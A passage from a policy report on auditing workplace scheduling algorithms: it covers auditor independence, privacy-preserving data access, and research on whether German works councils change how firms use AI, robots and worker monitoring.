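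The law would not help the picker in any case, because it doesn't cover shifts or part-time status. An agreement that borrows its method should also require the employer to explain and correct any large gap, and to publish an entry even when it believes no audit is necessary. Readers could then tell whether the employer had considered the question or ignored it.

### Choosing the auditor

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) quotes the New York rules, which define a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". Under those rules, an auditor may not have helped to develop or use the tool, and may not work for the employer or the supplier or have a financial interest in either. But the employer can still choose and pay the auditor, who may hope for the same job next year. Each kind of auditor has some such weakness:

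| Auditor | Advantage | Weakness | Suitable work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Knows the systems and can check them every week | Answers to the managers who set the targets | Routine checks and alerts |
| Joint team from management and the council | Combines technical knowledge with knowledge of the work | May disagree, and may lack statistical skills | Choosing questions, finding causes |
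| Outside auditor | Has no part in the decisions | Costs more, and may depend on repeat business | Disputes, and yearly checks of pay or dismissals |

The warehouse could use all three without paying for three full audits. An internal analyst would check the rota each week, and a joint team would decide which patterns to investigate. Once a year, an outside auditor would repeat a few of the tests. To protect the auditor's independence, the council could choose the auditor from three candidates, the employer would pay a fee fixed in advance, and neither side could end the contract because it disliked the findings. The council and the employer should receive the report at the same time.

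### Who may see the records

An auditor who compares groups of workers rarely needs their names. This matters because employers can fairly object that workers did not agree to let a stranger study their attendance and scores. When Binns and colleagues studied Uber drivers' data, a senior member of staff at Worker Info Exchange first prepared the files on a laptop that never left the organisation's office. The researchers then removed drivers' names and email addresses and replaced their Uber numbers with codes. Worker Info Exchange could still identify a driver if necessary, but the researchers could not.

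Totals can also reveal an individual's result. If one table covers all 22 part-timers and another covers 21 of them, anyone can subtract one from the other to learn the omitted person's result. The auditor should therefore combine small groups and avoid publishing tables that differ by only one or two people.

Some comparisons need information that the employer should not have. The council may want to know whether union members lose more shifts than other workers, but a manager could use a list of members to punish them. With its members' consent, the union could give the list directly to the outside auditor, who would match it with the records and report only the totals. The same method works for health or ethnic origin, if enough workers volunteer the information.

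An auditor can often compare the shifts of two groups without seeing the scheduler's formula, which suppliers want to keep secret, because the comparison requires only the scheduler's inputs and results. The auditor can also submit two invented pickers who differ only in their contracts and see whether the scheduler ranks them differently. If these methods don't reveal the cause of a gap, someone has to examine the formula. An expert bound to secrecy could do this and tell the council, for example, that stoppages count against pickers, without revealing the rest of the calculation.

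A secure data room protects both kinds of information. The auditor analyses the records there on a computer without an internet connection, and may take out only results that a second person has checked. Statistics offices in several countries let researchers use confidential data in a similar way. The employer shouldn't run the room alone, because it could watch which questions the auditor asks or remove files that reflect badly on it. The auditor can detect changed files by comparing their hashes with those the council holds.

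The audit's findings must not be kept secret. Council members who learn in confidence that part-timers lose more shifts, and can't tell the part-timers, are worse off than before the audit. The agreement should therefore list what everyone may read, including the audit's question and method, the results for each group, any fault found and the date it was corrected.

Employers may also fear that an audit will produce evidence against them in court. Some may prefer not to audit at all, or may ask a lawyer to commission the audit so that they can try to keep the report confidential. Employers would find an audit agreement easier to accept if it gave them a short, fixed period to correct a fault before publication. The agreement should not require workers to give up their claims, and if a deadline for suing is close, the people affected need to be told about the fault at once.

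*Data Laws at Work* raises a more basic objection, that laws should restrict harmful practices instead of mainly making them visible. It finds that drivers who won access to information from Uber and Ola in court could not use it to bring about systematic improvements. This is a strong argument against an audit that ends with a report, as New York's may, but a weaker one against an audit whose results have agreed consequences. For example, the warehouse's agreement could require the employer to stop using scores to assign shifts if it has not explained or corrected a confirmed gap within 30 days, and to offer shifts in rotation until it has.

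## What participation has been found to change

Studies of participation have to separate three questions: whether representatives take part, whether the system changes as a result, and whether work then improves without a loss of output. Most of the available figures measure only whether representatives take part. A works council can, for example, attend every meeting about a scheduling system without changing it. It can also win a change, such as a lower picking target, that helps the pickers but slows the warehouse.

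### How often councils take part

Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026), in *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, conducted a telephone survey of German companies with works councils for the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin. Interviewers spoke to a manager at each of 385 companies in 2024 and 440 in 2025. They also spoke to a works council member, usually the chair, at 224 of those companies in 2024 and 233 in 2025.

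In 2025, 53% of the councils took part in introducing new technology, 44% in monitoring its use and 35% in planning it. None of these shares had changed significantly since 2024. The planning figure is the most worrying, because German law entitles all these councils to a discussion at that stage.

Krzywdzinski and Wotschack report that works councils and management cooperate in about half the companies, while in the other half councils have to fight even for rights that the law guarantees them. Co-determination law can't explain the difference, because the same law applies to all the companies, as it did in the comparison of three German technology companies.

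Some of the councils' other answers changed more:

| What works councils reported | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Enough information from management to understand the AI in use | 25% | 37% |
| Enough opportunities for training | 42% | 57% |
| No steps taken to build up their own knowledge of AI | 70% | 51% |
| Use of the right to an expert at the employer's expense | 16% | 17% |
| Disputes with management over what counts as AI | 22% | 28% |
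| High or very high acceptance of AI among employees | 28% | 40% |
| Companies with a specific agreement on AI | 4 | 31 |

Among the 160 companies that took part in both years, the number with an AI agreement rose from two to 12, so a change in which companies took part can't explain the growth. But the 31 agreements represent only about 13% of the councils interviewed, and they are counted equally regardless of their clauses, whether they copy out the statute or let the council read every ranking.

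The disputes over definitions probably have a practical cause, since an employer who calls a product ordinary software may avoid paying for an expert.

These companies are not typical German workplaces. About half had more than 250 employees, none had fewer than 50, and the survey concentrated on industries where AI seemed most useful. Cooperation was somewhat more common in the larger companies, so the true average is probably lower. According to Stettes (2025), *Proliferation of works councils and the desire for interest representation*, only 7% of workplaces with five or more employees have a works council. Much of the AI in the survey also had little to do with managing people. A quarter of the companies used or tested it in personnel work, mostly to answer employees' questions or screen applications.

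Managers can give a more positive account. Schneider, Stettes and Vogel, using a company panel run by the employer-funded German Economic Institute, report that in 2018 more than 90% of managements either agreed with the works council from the start or eventually negotiated a joint solution. That doesn't necessarily contradict the Weizenbaum figures, because a company can reach a joint solution about software that its council first heard of after the purchase.

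In the 2024 wave, employees accepted AI more readily where councils and workers had taken part in introducing it. This is a correlation, and participation may not be the cause. Acceptance rose between the two waves while involvement stayed flat, so something else must have caused that rise. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack suggest that people had become used to chatbots in their private lives.

### Sensors in a logistics company

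Studying a single company makes it easier to see whether participation changes a system. Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling (2024), in *Between control and participation*, followed a German logistics company with more than 10,000 employees as it began to measure manual work with sensors, some worn by workers and some fixed around the building. Software sorted the readings into movements such as walking, bending and lifting, then calculated walking distances and waiting times. It could also have tracked each worker in real time.

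The works council prevented that. Its IT committee examined the software, and the council and management tried it at four sites whose local councils had consented. They then signed an agreement that makes taking part voluntary, keeps the data anonymous, and forbids measurement during breaks and the use of results to judge individuals. Management promised not to cut jobs. Its engineers used the data to propose shorter walking routes, packaging machines at bottlenecks and racks that required less bending.

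It is hard to know how much of this restraint came from the council. Head office had started the project mainly to get better data than managers' gut feeling, and had no specific savings target. Krzywdzinski and colleagues credit the talks with the council and local managers for steering the project towards better processes and away from pressure on individuals. The council's influence would have been tested more severely if the employer had bought the sensors to find slow workers.

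The workers nevertheless ended up with less influence. At first the engineers needed their knowledge and cooperation. They asked workers about awkward workstations and machine faults, and knew from experience that people who distrusted the sensors would leave them off or deliberately work more slowly. Once the measurements were complete, the engineers no longer depended on the workers. Engineers at head office went through hundreds of charts with data analysts and local managers, without any workers. Some workers called themselves "lab rats". Krzywdzinski and colleagues conclude that the system centralised knowledge and disempowered workers, although surveillance had not been management's aim.

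Anonymity also did not remove the risk of higher targets. Management planned to use the best sites' figures to set targets for the others, and it could raise a whole warehouse's target without identifying any worker.

In this study, the researchers formally interviewed managers, engineers and data scientists, but talked to workers informally during a two-day visit. They give no figures for output or injuries before and after. The company had no workshops in which workers and managers discussed improvements, and its engineers had long set standard times by older methods, so workers may have had little influence to lose. A single case can't show how common this outcome is.

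Krzywdzinski and colleagues advise representatives to negotiate over workers' part in using the data, as well as over privacy. This advice is useful to the picker's council because an anonymity clause would not help an engineer understand why output drops on Tuesdays. The pickers know that the conveyors stop for maintenance, and someone has to ask them before the low figure is used to argue for a new target.

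### An experiment in three factories

*Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment for the OECD in which workers at three German manufacturing firms used a simulated algorithmic management system. Changing the simulation affected both productivity and job quality, which represented the interests of the firm and the workers respectively. In consultations, workers, managers and works council representatives agreed on a design that they judged kept the productivity gains and improved the jobs.

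This is a more direct test than a survey, because participants could examine and change an actual design. But the finding rests on their judgments, and managers and council members who have just negotiated a compromise have some reason to think well of it. A simulation also doesn't put the design under the pressure of a real busy period, such as the Christmas rush. Agreement in three firms doesn't show how often consultation would succeed elsewhere, and Milanez calls for trials with more participants and in other sectors and countries.

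Much also depends on which change the two sides discuss. Leaving conveyor stoppages out of the picking score doesn't reduce the warehouse's output, and it might even help if pickers stop rushing to make up the lost hour. Cutting the target from 100 items an hour to 90 could well reduce output. The experiment supports the claim that some changes don't reduce output and that consultation can find them. It helps a council less when the two sides' interests conflict.

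The OECD had reached a similar conclusion from surveys in early 2022 of more than 5,000 workers and 2,000 employers in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. *The impact of AI on the workplace* reports that training and consultation were both associated with better outcomes for workers. The surveys predate ChatGPT, and an association can't show whether the training and consultation came before the better outcomes. The OECD repeated the surveys in 2026 with more than 22,000 workers and 8,000 employers. *The employment impact of AI*, an OECD brief based on the 2026 surveys, finds no sign so far of widespread job losses caused by AI, but that finding doesn't show whether consultation improves the jobs that remain.

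### Robots in plants with and without councils

The most careful attempt to isolate the effect of works councils is *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025), which combines a survey of German plants with their workers' employment records. It covers 17,721 production workers in 718 plants, some of which first bought industrial robots between 2015 and 2018.

Comparing robot plants that have councils with robot plants that don't would be misleading, because the former tend to be larger and pay better anyway. The researchers therefore paired each worker in a robot plant with a similar worker in a plant without robots, always with the same council status. They then took the difference between two differences:

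Council effect = (robots − no robots, with a council) − (robots − no robots, without a council)

Suppose that, among plants with councils, 91% of workers are still there after three years if the plant has robots, and 87% if it is a comparable plant without them. At plants without councils, 88% of workers are still there, with or without robots. The council effect is then (91 − 87) − (88 − 88), or four percentage points. These percentages are invented, but the study's estimate is also about four points.

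Workers aged 55 and over gained most from having a council. They were about two percentage points more likely to have a job anywhere in the years after the robots arrived, whereas younger workers who left usually found other work. Routine manual workers who stayed earned around 3.5% more in plants with a council, because plants without one cut their pay. Both effects fit councils' powers over dismissals and pay grades.

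The effect on job security appeared only where replacements were easy to find. When labour was scarce, plants without councils kept their workers too.

The results on productivity are weaker. Plants with councils bought about as many robots per worker as the others, but more of the large, fenced-off kind that researchers associate with higher output. They also trained a larger share of their workers. The difference was about five percentage points before the robots arrived, almost 15 around the time they arrived and seven afterwards. ZEW's *Technologisation*, a press release about the study, suggests that suitable robots and well-trained workers together explain the higher productivity.

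That is a reasonable explanation, but Findeisen and colleagues say that these plant comparisons do not identify causal effects. Plants with councils were about 12% more productive than plants without them before the robots and 30% more productive afterwards, but the first estimate is so imprecise that the gap could have been just as large from the start.

A robot is also very different from shift-scheduling software, because it doesn't rank anyone. The study gives good grounds to expect that councils protect jobs when technology changes, but it doesn't show that they make automated decisions fairer.

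### More monitoring where workers have representatives

The evidence on monitoring, which is closer to the picker's situation, is less favourable to advocates of participation. Belloc, Burdin and colleagues (2023), in *Contested Transparency*, analysed a 2019 survey of more than 21,000 workplaces in 28 European countries. Workplaces with employee representatives were 3.6 percentage points more likely to monitor performance with data analytics than similar workplaces without them.

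To better isolate the effect of representation, the researchers used the fact that in many countries employees gain a right to representatives when their workplace reaches a certain size. If the threshold is 50, a workplace with 52 employees should resemble one with 48 in most other ways. Among workplaces within four employees of the threshold, those above it were 4.6 percentage points more likely to have representatives and also 4.6 percentage points more likely to use digital monitoring.

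Those two figures are hard to reconcile. If the threshold affected monitoring only by creating new representative bodies, nearly every workplace that gained one must have started monitoring because of it. Some of the effect may come from stronger rights for existing representatives, or from other rules that begin at the same size, and some is probably due to chance. The effect on monitoring was no longer statistically significant when the researchers looked only at workplaces even closer to the threshold. The study therefore gives decent evidence that representatives don't prevent monitoring, though only rather weak evidence that they cause it.

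Schneider and colleagues found no significant link between how digitalised a German company was and whether it had a works council. About 10% of companies in both the more and the less digitalised groups had one.

Belloc and colleagues attribute their result to trust. Workers may resist monitoring less if representatives limit what the employer can do with the data, and less resistance makes the technology more useful to the employer. The logistics company fits this explanation, since workers there accepted the sensors mainly because they trusted the council and their shift leaders, not because they understood the purpose. An employer therefore benefits from workers' trust in the council when the council consents to monitoring. The council ought to get enforceable limits in return, but the European survey doesn't show what limits representatives had obtained.

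### Better-run firms and other explanations

Good management might lead a company to consult its council, test software properly and train its supervisors. Its workers would then be happier with the software than workers elsewhere, even if the consultation had changed nothing. This could explain much of the association in the OECD surveys and the link with acceptance in the Weizenbaum survey.

The robot study deals with part of this problem, since its comparison cancels out any advantage that plants with councils have both with and without robots. It doesn't remove advantages that matter only when robots arrive; for example, good managers may be especially good at introducing new machines. Even the finding about scarce labour fits both explanations, because either a council or a considerate employer might keep people in their jobs when replacements are plentiful.

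The kind of system an employer plans to buy could also affect whether it consults the council. An employer that wants to score workers and dismiss the slowest has much more reason to keep the council out of the discussion than one buying a harmless tool. Consultation would then be more common with better systems even if it had not improved them.

Surveys have a further weakness when the same person answers all the questions. A council chair who gets on well with management may rate both the council's influence and the workforce's mood generously. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack reduce this risk by interviewing both sides. On average, the two sides gave similar accounts of AI's effects on work, but within individual companies they often disagreed.

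A large employer could settle some of these questions by experiment. If a company with 40 warehouses is going to introduce scheduling software anyway, it could consult workers at 20 of them, chosen at random, before fixing the settings, and consult workers at the other 20 six months later. The random choice would make it hard to attribute differences in shifts, injuries, resignations and orders per hour during those six months to better managers. In Germany, the company would need the works councils' agreement.

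The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, a project that runs until September 2028, is studying how German works councils affect the kind of AI that firms adopt, using company records and new employer surveys. It describes worker voice as a "largely unstudied" way of steering AI towards workers' interests.

### Whether records prevent wrong decisions

None of these studies measured whether inventories or decision records reduce the number of wrong decisions. Nearly 90% of the managers in the OECD's six-country survey said their firm had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or worker consultation, but the OECD says more research is needed to measure how well these work.

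The evidence that records help comes mainly from disputes such as the Uber and Foodinho cases, in which records, or the lack of them, counted against the company. Exposing a bad decision does not prevent the next one unless somebody changes the system.

Error prevention is hard to measure because better records reveal more errors. If the warehouse starts to log conveyor stoppages, its count of known wrong scores will jump in the first month, even though the software is no worse. A fair trial would have to count errors the same way everywhere. For example, all the warehouses could keep full records, but in half of them only the researchers could open the files until the trial ended. Independent reviewers would then re-examine a random sample from both groups, and the employer would compensate anyone who had lost pay through an error.

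Such a trial would be large but feasible. Reviewers would need about 1,140 decisions from each group to detect a fall in the share of wrong decisions from 4% to 2%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power. At 20 minutes per decision, reviewing both groups would take about 760 hours. In practice they would need more decisions, because those made in one warehouse share the same settings and tend to be wrong together. Reviewers would therefore learn much more from 50 decisions at each of 46 warehouses than from 1,140 at each of two.
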